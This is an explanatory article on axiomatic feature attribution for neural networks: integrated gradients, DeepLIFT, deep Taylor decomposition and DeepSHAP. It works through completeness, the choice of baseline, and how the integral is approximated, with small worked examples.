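# Axiomatic attribution for deep networks: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP

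## What it means to divide a network's output among its inputs

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a set of medical measurements, and returns a number for each part of that input. The number is that part's share in the output, positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. A doctor can use the shares to see which pixels of an eye scan led a network to grade a disease as severe, and an engineer can use them to look for the cause of a wrong answer.

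Deep neural networks make this difficult because they pass their inputs through many layers of nonlinear arithmetic, so no single coefficient corresponds to a single pixel. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP are four methods for dividing the output, all dating from 2015 to 2017. All four require the shares to add up to either the output or its change from the output at a reference input. Much of the argument over which to trust concerns axioms, which are precise conditions that a method satisfies only if they hold for every network.

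### The task

A network here is a function F that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns a single number, such as the score for the label "fireboat". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a second input x′, the baseline. The baseline represents the absence of signal; for a network that recognises objects in photographs, they use an all-black image. They include a baseline because people ordinarily assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

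A linear model's output can be divided among its inputs with little dispute. If F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, then moving feature i from its baseline value xᵢ′ to its actual value xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), whatever values the other features have, and these changes add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′). With an all-zero baseline, each feature's share is its coefficient times its value, a product that people who work with regression models routinely inspect. Nonlinear models have no fixed wᵢ to multiply by, so people disagree about how to divide their output.

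### ReLU, gradients and backpropagation

The bends come from the neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The gradient of F at x is the list of its partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model ∂F/∂xᵢ is the coefficient wᵢ, so the gradient is the obvious substitute for these coefficients when a model lacks them.

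Backpropagation computes the gradient by working back from the output to the inputs, layer by layer, and multiplying local derivatives together according to the chain rule. At a ReLU the local derivative is 1 if the input was positive and 0 if it was negative, so a ReLU with a negative input passes no signal back. One backward pass yields the derivatives for every feature, so the gradient takes little compute even for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 features.

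### Why the gradient alone will not do

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises in step with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1, a flattening usually called saturation. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But at x = 2 the ReLU receives 1 − 2 = −1, so its derivative and the gradient of s are both 0, and attributing the output by gradient would assign x a contribution of 0.

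Large networks saturate as well. The example in the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* is Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, which gave a photograph of a fireboat a score of 0.999961 for the correct label. The integrated gradients team multiplied each derivative by the value of its pixel, a method that goes by the name of gradient times input:

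aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Over the whole photograph, the products added up to about 0.000046. They also highlighted pixels below a bridge that seemed unrelated to the boat. The team tested copies of the photograph dimmed towards black. As brightness increased from black, the score rose steeply while the picture was still very dark, then levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness. At full brightness, the slope was almost zero.

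Switching features off one at a time and measuring the change in output also fails when the output saturates. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a two-input network whose output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so each would get a share of zero, even though setting both to 0 lowers the output by 1.

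Attributions based on derivatives at a single point can also add up to more than the change in output. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm that imports a good and pays the product of amount, unit price and exchange rate. Suppose the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. The bill then rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each partial derivative at the final values by the change in its variable gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These total 130.5, about half as much again as the actual rise.

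### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on evaluating attribution methods empirically because no test they could think of separated a bad method from a badly behaved model, or either of these from side effects of altering the data. One existing test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score falls. But the score may fall only because the altered photograph is unlike anything in the network's training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But the surroundings may also affect the network's output, as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly apparently did in one of their examples. Axioms avoid these problems because one can prove that a method satisfies them without examining any particular network.

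In the table below, aᵢ(F) is the attribution of feature i for network F, input x and baseline x′. When only one network is involved, aᵢ(F) is shortened to aᵢ.

| Axiom | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. | a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′) |
| Conservation | The relevance entering a layer equals the relevance leaving it. | F(x) = … = Σ R in layer l+1 = Σ R in layer l = … = Σ R over the features |
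| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. | If xⱼ = xⱼ′ for all j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then aᵢ ≠ 0 |
| Dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero. | If ∂F/∂zᵢ = 0 at every point z, then aᵢ = 0 |
| Linearity | The attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. | aᵢ(αF + βG) = α·aᵢ(F) + β·aᵢ(G) |
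| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. | If F(z) = G(z) at every z, then aᵢ(F) = aᵢ(G) for all i |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal attributions. | If F(…, zᵢ, …, zⱼ, …) = F(…, zⱼ, …, zᵢ, …) at every z, xᵢ = xⱼ and xᵢ′ = xⱼ′, then aᵢ = aⱼ |

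Completeness is called summation-to-delta in DeepLIFT, local accuracy in SHAP, efficiency in game theory and budget balance in the economics of cost sharing. In relevance propagation, which assigns each neuron a relevance R as its share of the output, it takes the form of conservation. The relevances in each layer sum to F(x) rather than to the difference between F(x) and the output at the baseline, and these are equal when the output at the baseline is zero.

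Requiring the attributions to sum to the output is a weak constraint by itself. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* with two absurd rules that meet it. One gives every pixel an equal share, and the other gives everything to the first pixel. The equal split also satisfies sensitivity, linearity, implementation invariance and symmetry preservation. Only the dummy axiom rules it out, because the equal split gives a share to pixels that the function ignores.

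Sundararajan and colleagues write that completeness implies sensitivity, since if only one feature has changed, the whole difference must go to it. That follows only for methods that give nothing to unchanged features, such as integrated gradients. The first-pixel rule can be complete and still give zero to the one pixel that changed.

Implementation invariance is less obviously desirable than the other axioms. A network often has more adjustable weights than its function requires, so two training runs may end at different weights that compute the same function. It would be odd if the explanation of an output depended on which run we picked. Gradients satisfy this axiom automatically because a derivative depends on the function, not on how the network computes it, but they can violate sensitivity, as s(x) showed.

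Proving that a method satisfies an axiom supports the method only to the extent that the axiom itself is justified. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, and that the real choice is which axioms to keep. This seems right, but users must still decide which axioms suit their question.

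### Two networks that compute one function

Sundararajan and colleagues built a pair of very small networks to compare methods by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

f subtracts 1 after passing x₁ through a ReLU, whereas g subtracts it before. Their outputs are still always equal. If x₁ is at least 1, both networks subtract ReLU(x₂) from x₁ − 1. If x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives a negative number in f and zero or less in g, so both return 0.

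At the input (3, 1), f computes 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and g computes 2 − 1 = 1. At the baseline (0, 0), both return 0. Completeness therefore requires a₁ + a₂ = 1.

Every ReLU in both networks has a positive input at (3, 1), so near that point both networks equal x₁ − x₂ − 1, with gradient (1, −1). Gradient times input gives (3 × 1, 1 × (−1)) = (3, −1). The signs are sensible, and the result is the same for f and g, as implementation invariance requires. But completeness fails, because the two shares sum to 2, twice the actual output. They exceed the output by 1 because they leave out the constant −1, which belongs to neither feature.

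Shrikumar and colleagues show how awkward such constants can be, using a single ReLU with a bias of −10. When x is slightly above 10, the output is slightly above zero, but gradient times input assigns slightly more than 10 to x and −10 to the bias. When x is slightly below 10, both attributions are zero, so a tiny change in x can change each attribution by about 10.

Completeness fixes the total for f and g but not how it is split. The pairs (2, −1), (1.5, −0.5) and (1, 0) all sum to 1, and there is some argument for each.

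### Where the methods came from

Economists faced this kind of choice decades earlier. When several parties use a common service, the total cost rarely equals the sum of what it would cost to serve each one alone, and somebody has to decide how much each party pays. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value as an answer for cooperative games. Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For a network, the players are the features, and a feature joins the coalition when it switches from its baseline value to its actual value. Its Shapley value is the average effect of that switch on the output, over all orders in which the features can switch.

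Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the idea to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, applied it to services that an organisation buys in bulk and many small users pay for, where the rates have to be fair and cover all the costs. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) extended the framework from costs to any function whose variables change, and called the condition that all the costs are covered "completeness". The cost-sharing literature also includes theorems that characterise methods by their axioms, such as one by Friedman (2004) in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*.

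A separate line of work began with image recognition. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, July 2015) proposed passing a network's output backwards from layer to layer under the conservation rule. It acknowledged that conservation alone does not determine a unique answer or guarantee a meaningful one. Montavon and colleagues, an overlapping group, thought the choice of propagation rules had been mostly heuristic, and in December 2015 they offered a derivation called deep Taylor decomposition. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, using a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) around a root point, a nearby point where that relevance is zero.

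DeepLIFT came from Stanford. *Not Just a Black Box* introduced it in 2016, and the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues added an option to treat positive and negative contributions separately. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network as backpropagation does, but it replaces each derivative with a multiplier, which is a contribution divided by the change in the input that caused it.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues at Google, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies each component of the average by the change in its feature. As they acknowledge, this is mathematically Aumann and Shapley's cost-sharing method with a network in place of the cost function.

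Also in 2017, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced SHAP, a framework that treats several existing methods as approximations to Shapley values. It also introduced DeepSHAP, a variant for deep networks that combined DeepLIFT's multipliers with Shapley values of small network components. This first version compared the input with a single baseline, the average input. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) argued for computing attributions separately for each baseline and then averaging them, which is a different calculation for a nonlinear network. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) kept that correction in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, so the later DeepSHAP runs a DeepLIFT-style backward pass once for every baseline in a background distribution and averages the results to approximate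 Shapley values.

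## Choosing the output to explain and the baseline to compare it with

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′), but the user must first choose the output F and the baseline x′. A classifier computes several numbers that could serve as F, and any input of the right shape could serve as x′. These choices can change the total, or even its sign, whichever method is used to divide it.

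### Probability or logit

Most classifiers compute raw scores, called logits, and convert them to probabilities in a last step. With two possible answers there is usually one logit y, and the last step is the sigmoid function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which equals 0.5 at y = 0 and flattens out close to 1 when y is large. With K possible answers there is a logit z_c for each class c, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

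p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the logit, and they use a small example to show the problem with explaining the probability instead. Let the logit be y = x₁ + x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5.

| Input | Logit | Probability | Shares in the probability | Shares in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 50 | about 1 | about (0.5, 0) | (50, 0) |
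| (100, 100) | 200 | about 1 | about (0.25, 0.25) | (100, 100) |

The probability can rise by at most 0.5 from this baseline, however strong the evidence. Although x₁ doubles from the first input to the second, its attribution for the probability halves because x₂ now accounts for part of the same 0.5. Anyone comparing the two explanations would conclude that x₁ mattered less for the second input.

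Attributions for the probability still correctly divide the probability among the inputs, and it may be the right output to explain if, for example, an insurer uses it to set premiums. Sundararajan and colleagues defined F as a function with values between 0 and 1, and in a translation system they explained the probability of each output word. Sarpong and Commey take F to be the logit. Either choice is defensible, but attributions for a probability cannot be compared with attributions for a logit.

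Logits have a problem of their own when there are several classes. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e⁵ and leaves every probability as it was. A feature can therefore have a large share in the logit for "cat" without making "cat" any more probable, if it raises all the other logits equally. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all classes. If C(i, c) is the contribution of feature i to the logit of class c, the corrected contribution is

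C′(i, c) = C(i, c) − (C(i, 1) + … + C(i, K)) / K

Suppose a feature contributes 4 to the logit for "cat", 4 to "dog" and 1 to "ship". Subtracting the mean, 3, gives corrected contributions of 1, 1 and −2. The corrected contributions to "cat", summed over all features, equal the change in its logit minus the average change over the classes, rather than the full change.

Often the question is why the network preferred one class to another, and then the difference between the two logits is a better F than either logit alone. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, because the softmax denominators cancel. In the example, the feature contributes 3 to the "cat" logit minus the "ship" logit and 0 to the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit, with or without the correction. Shrikumar and colleagues used such differences to choose which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten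 8 into a 3 or a 6.

A language model has a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, so the user must also choose which token's logit to explain. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explained the word that came next in a story, because its human participants had heard that word. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which evaluates models that take both pictures and text, explained the token that the model ranked first. The two choices differ whenever the model predicts the next token wrongly. F can also be a quantity other than an answer's score. For example, *XU-RS* (2026) attributes the width of a language model's uncertainty about its answer to the tokens of the question.

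### What the baseline stands for

The running example shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline x′. The cases below keep the input at (3, 1), where f and g both return 1, and vary only the baseline.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | −1 |

Between (2, 0) and (3, 1) both networks equal x₁ − x₂ − 1, so the split is as uncontroversial as in a linear model. Both features rise by 1, so x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes −1, and the total is 0 because these contributions cancel. With (2, 0) as the baseline, we are explaining why the output stayed the same while both features changed, whereas with (0, 0) we are explaining why there is any output.

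Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Sundararajan and colleagues are more specific. They want the output at the baseline to be close to zero, so that the shares can be read as shares in the output itself and the baseline can drop out of the story. (For the sigmoid above, this works for the logit but not for the probability, which is 0.5 when there is no evidence either way.)

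"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also explains why a near-zero output isn't enough for a baseline. One can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration. The paper therefore adds a second condition, that the baseline should carry no signal. This condition is the harder one to meet, because what counts as "no signal" depends on what the input values represent.

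### Features that equal their baseline value

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values credit a feature only for its change from xᵢ′ to xᵢ, so a feature gets zero if the two values are equal. For instance, with the baseline at (3, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets −1, even though the output would be 0 if x₁ were 0.

In a photograph, this means that black pixels receive no attribution when the baseline is black. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale received no attribution. They then tried other single colours as the baseline, and each time the pixels of that colour received no attribution, even where they were part of the main object.

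Sturmfels and colleagues themselves reply to this that a baseline is supposed to define what is missing, and nobody wants missing features to get credit. That is fair if black means missing, but in a picture of a killer whale, black is part of the animal. Their medical example shows a more serious problem. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of all zeros, the explanation of such a patient's high risk would give blood sugar no credit.

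This happens with real medical data too. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studies manometry recordings, which show the pressure along a patient's gullet as an image. In some diseases the normal wave of pressure is absent, so the diseased region has low values. An all-zero baseline nearly matches those values, so the attribution is weak where it should be strongest.

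### Baselines for images

A black image is a useful baseline because it is a valid input, people see it as containing no objects, and object recognisers tend to give it near-zero scores. Sundararajan and colleagues also considered noise, which contains no object either, but thought black might show edges more cleanly. Noise avoids favouring one colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance and so receive no attribution.

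Sturmfels and colleagues considered several other baselines. One is the valid image whose pixels differ most from those of the photograph. No pixel can match this baseline, but it is close to a negative of the photograph, so it still contains much information about the object. Another is a blurred copy of the photograph, which removes information in a way that seems natural to people. But a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring, so this baseline gives more attribution to fine detail than to smooth surfaces. A third method, expected gradients, uses many training images as baselines and averages the attributions. Averaging prevents a chance match with one baseline from reducing a pixel's attribution to zero, but it requires more computation.

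It also replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge. The same is true of newer methods that sample baselines, such as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), which connects sampling baselines to weighting the points along the path.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared their candidate baselines without choosing a best one. On 1,000 correctly classified photographs, they removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines, but a blurred baseline did about as well when the pixels were removed by blurring. This suggests that the test partly favors baselines that resemble the removal method.

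Geiger and colleagues argue that a medical baseline should be a plausible scan, close to the patient's own, in which the network detects no evidence of disease. They generate one for each patient, using either of two methods. The first compresses the scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier predicts a healthy patient, and decompresses it. The second adds noise to the scan and removes it with a diffusion model steered towards healthy images. The table gives the fraction of the attribution from integrated gradients that fell outside the region annotated as diseased, so lower is better.

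| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Mean of healthy scans | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 50 training scans, averaged | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version, from compressed code | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, from diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

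The generated baselines perform better, though on chest X-rays the blurred scan is about as good, and even there most of the attribution falls outside the annotated region. Part of the advantage arises because a pixel gets zero attribution wherever the healthy version equals the original scan, so a generator that edits only the diseased region will concentrate the attribution there whatever the classifier does. But the classifier's gradients do contribute, because when Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between the scan and its healthy version as the explanation, between 87% and 97% of it fell outside the annotated region.

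As with boxes drawn around objects in photographs, a better score here need not mean a more faithful account of the network.

### Measurements and DNA

In tabular data, the meaning of zero can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model with gender as one feature. With an all-zero baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 under one coding and −10 under the opposite coding, even though the predictions are identical.

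Using the average of the data as the baseline removes this dependence on coding. As with any baseline, a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, so a person of average height and weight gets zero for both. The average may also not match any real example. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the mean state of a physical system may never occur, in which case a model trained on realistic states can behave unreliably there.

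DNA networks usually receive four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Shrikumar and colleagues tried two baselines on such data. The first puts the background frequencies of the letters, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, at every position. It favours no single letter, but real sequences never have fractional values. The second shuffles the sequence being explained, which keeps the proportions of the letters but breaks up the short patterns that proteins bind to. Some positions keep their letter by chance and get zero attribution, so they averaged over several shuffles. They found the results sensible with either baseline.

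### The constant-shift test

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) designed a test based on the fact that what a pixel value of zero represents is arbitrary. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then they built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 (black) to 0 (white).

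The second network needs no training. If the input is shifted by m, a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b receives w·(x + m) instead of w·x, and changing its bias to b − w·m cancels the difference. All later computations stay the same, as do the output and the gradient. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

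Gradient times input fails, because it multiplies the same gradient by different pixel values. Integrated gradients fails with an all-zero baseline, which is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second. It passes if the baseline is the darkest pixel value in each dataset, 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

Kindermans and colleagues then found shifts for which this baseline also fails. When they added a checkerboard to every image, it appeared in the attributions. They also designed a shift that would make gradient times input produce a drawing of a cat for one chosen digit. The cat appeared in the integrated gradients too, with either baseline. Deep Taylor decomposition failed with a root point at zero and passed with one computed from the covariance of the data.

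The natural reply is that the baseline should shift with the input. If x′ becomes x′ + m, then x − x′ is unchanged, and so is the gradient at every corresponding point between them. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same attributions for any m, including the cat image. The darkest-pixel baseline failed on the checkerboard because it stayed uniform, while the shift had turned the black image it was meant to represent into a checkerboard.

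Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, propose an axiom called affine scale invariance. For example, converting a temperature feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit in the model, the input and the baseline should not change the attributions. Sun and Sundararajan had already proved that a class of methods including integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfies this axiom. In integrated gradients, rescaling a feature by c multiplies its difference from the baseline by c and divides the derivative by c, so their product stays the same.

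The running example fits this pattern. If we subtract 2 from x₁ and adjust the networks to match, the input becomes (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) now corresponds to (2, 0) in the original coordinates, so keeping it lowers the total from 1 to 0. Moving the baseline to (−2, 0) restores the total to 1.

The reply seems mathematically right, but Kindermans and colleagues' result still matters in practice, because adjusting the baseline to match a shift in the inputs requires knowing what the shift was. Someone who receives a trained model without a record of how its inputs were prepared may not know whether zero means black, white or average grey. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data first, but they admit that this works only for shifts that normalisation removes.

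### Baselines for language models

Language models turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Attribution methods give each number an attribution, and users add these up to get the token's attribution. The obvious baseline is an embedding of all zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues found that it worked well and suggested that this was because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes the zero embedding the limiting case of an unimportant word. But no token has that embedding. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a gradient-based attribution with a version integrated from a zero baseline, and concluded that the integration distorts attributions in large language models because part of the path from the baseline to the input lies outside what the model was trained on.

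Replacing words with real tokens avoids the zero embedding but requires choosing a neutral token. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* used token 0 throughout for one of its methods, so the baseline depends on how the vocabulary is numbered. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used the padding token, a filler that brings texts to equal length. Models ordinarily ignore padding, so a prompt that makes them process it as text is an unusual input.

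That study replaced the user's words and turned the picture black but kept the formatting tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) similarly kept the special tokens of RoBERTa, an older language model, fixed under four baselines: zeros, the mask token, padding and the mean embedding. Tokens that are the same in the input and the baseline get zero attribution, which is useful here because the whole total goes to the words that people care about.

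*XU-RS* instead uses real prompts from the training data as baselines, 256 for one model and three collections of 1,024 for another, so every baseline is ordinary text. But each word is then compared with whatever occupies the same position in an unrelated question, and it takes many prompts to average out the effect of those unrelated words.

A more radical option is to train the model to handle missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which is trained to fill in masked tokens. The proportion masked varies from none to all, so the model learns to handle both a single gap and an entirely blank text, and to treat the mask token as "no information here". The mask token is probably the best-founded baseline for text so far, but it is available only for models trained this way.

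Madsen and colleagues replace one token at a time with the mask token and record the change in the logit. These changes need not add up to the total change from masking every token, and they can all be zero when either of two words is enough for the answer, as in the saturated two-input network. Integrated gradients from an all-mask baseline would restore completeness, but the straight line from the mask's embedding to a word's embedding still passes through points that don't correspond to any token.

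## Computing integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so it also captures changes in the output at points before the network saturates.

### The formula and its completeness

The points on the line are x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

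An integral over an interval of length 1 is an average, so each feature's share is the change in that feature times the average partial derivative with respect to it along the line. As x goes from 0 to 2 in the saturating network s(x), the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so x receives the full share of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Completeness follows from ordinary calculus. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the network's output at each point on the line. As α increases, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so by the chain rule

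h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions on the right and, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, h(1) − h(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left. The same argument works for any smooth path between the two points, so the choice of a straight line needs a separate justification.

### The algorithm

The integral seldom has a formula that a program could simply evaluate, so Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it with a sum over m steps:

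1. Form the m inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m. With a black baseline, these are copies of the photograph that brighten from nearly black to normal.
2. Compute the gradient of F at each of them by backpropagation.
3. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by xᵢ − xᵢ′.
5. Add up the results and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′).

In the running example, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) consists of the points (3α, α). The input to the last ReLU of f is 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1, which is positive only when α is above 0.5. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second, with an average of (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5), which sum to 1, the change in f. g has the same gradient as f wherever both gradients exist, so its attributions are also (1.5, −0.5).

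The sum with m = 5 looks like this:

| α | Point | Input to the last ReLU of f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.6, 0.2) | −0.6 | (0, 0) |
| 0.4 | (1.2, 0.4) | −0.2 | (0, 0) |
| 0.6 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (1, −1) |
| 0.8 | (2.4, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1, −1) |
| 1.0 | (3, 1) | 1 | (1, −1) |

Three of the five gradients are (1, −1), so the average is (0.6, −0.6) and the estimate is (1.8, −0.6), which sums to 1.2 instead of 1. With 10 steps, five of the ten gradients are (1, −1) and the estimate is exact. At α = 0.5 the ReLU receives exactly 0, where software normally sets its derivative to 0. With 11 steps the sum is too high by 1/11, so adding steps does not always improve the estimate.

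### The completeness gap

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed attributions and F(x) − F(x′). The exact integral has a gap of zero, so any gap comes from approximating the integral. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap equals the integration error summed over the features. Because the gap measures only this error, it can be zero even when the baseline is absurd or the network is badly trained.

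The completeness gap can understate the integration error. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, note that positive and negative errors on different features can cancel, so the gap is a lower bound on the total error. Take F = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The true attributions are (0.5, −0.5), and five steps give (0.6, −0.6). Both pairs sum to 0, so the gap is zero even though each attribution is 20% too large in magnitude.

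Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compared approximate integrated gradients with exact values. For networks built from ReLUs and other piecewise-linear parts, their method finds every point where the line from baseline to input crosses a bend. The gradient is constant between bends, so one gradient per segment gives the exact integral. (For f, there are two segments, which meet at α = 0.5.) On three networks that classify small photographs, they computed the approximate attributions with the number of steps chosen in the recommended way, so that the attributions approximately added up. These attributions differed from the exact values by 25%, 24% and 45% on average. A small gap is necessary for an accurate result, but it is only weak evidence of one.

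### How many steps

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to keep the error within 5%, and they advised developers to check the sum of the attributions and add steps if it was inaccurate. For a translation system they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear.

Later language models have needed step counts near the top of that range. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but it was more erratic for a Qwen model, for which the paper used 1,000. One calculation in *XU-RS* used 512 points for most of its baselines and 2,048 for five difficult ones, for a total of 73,216 gradients. *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) found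 that the number of steps can drastically alter a language model's attributions, and recommends choosing it separately for each input.

Far fewer steps can be enough when the integral covers only part of a network. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) integrates over the internal feature maps of image classifiers instead of pixels. Its attributions had almost the same ranking with 20 steps as with 300, with a rank correlation above 0.998.

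### Better integration

The simplest improvement is to use the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. In the running example with five steps, the left ends give (1.2, −0.4) and the right ends give (1.8, −0.6), and their average is exactly (1.5, −0.5). On Sotoudeh and Thakur's three networks, getting reliably within 5% of the exact attributions took an average of 137, 150 and 269 samples with left ends, and 92, 92 and 223 with the trapezoidal rule. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples. For some images, the trapezoidal rule did worse.

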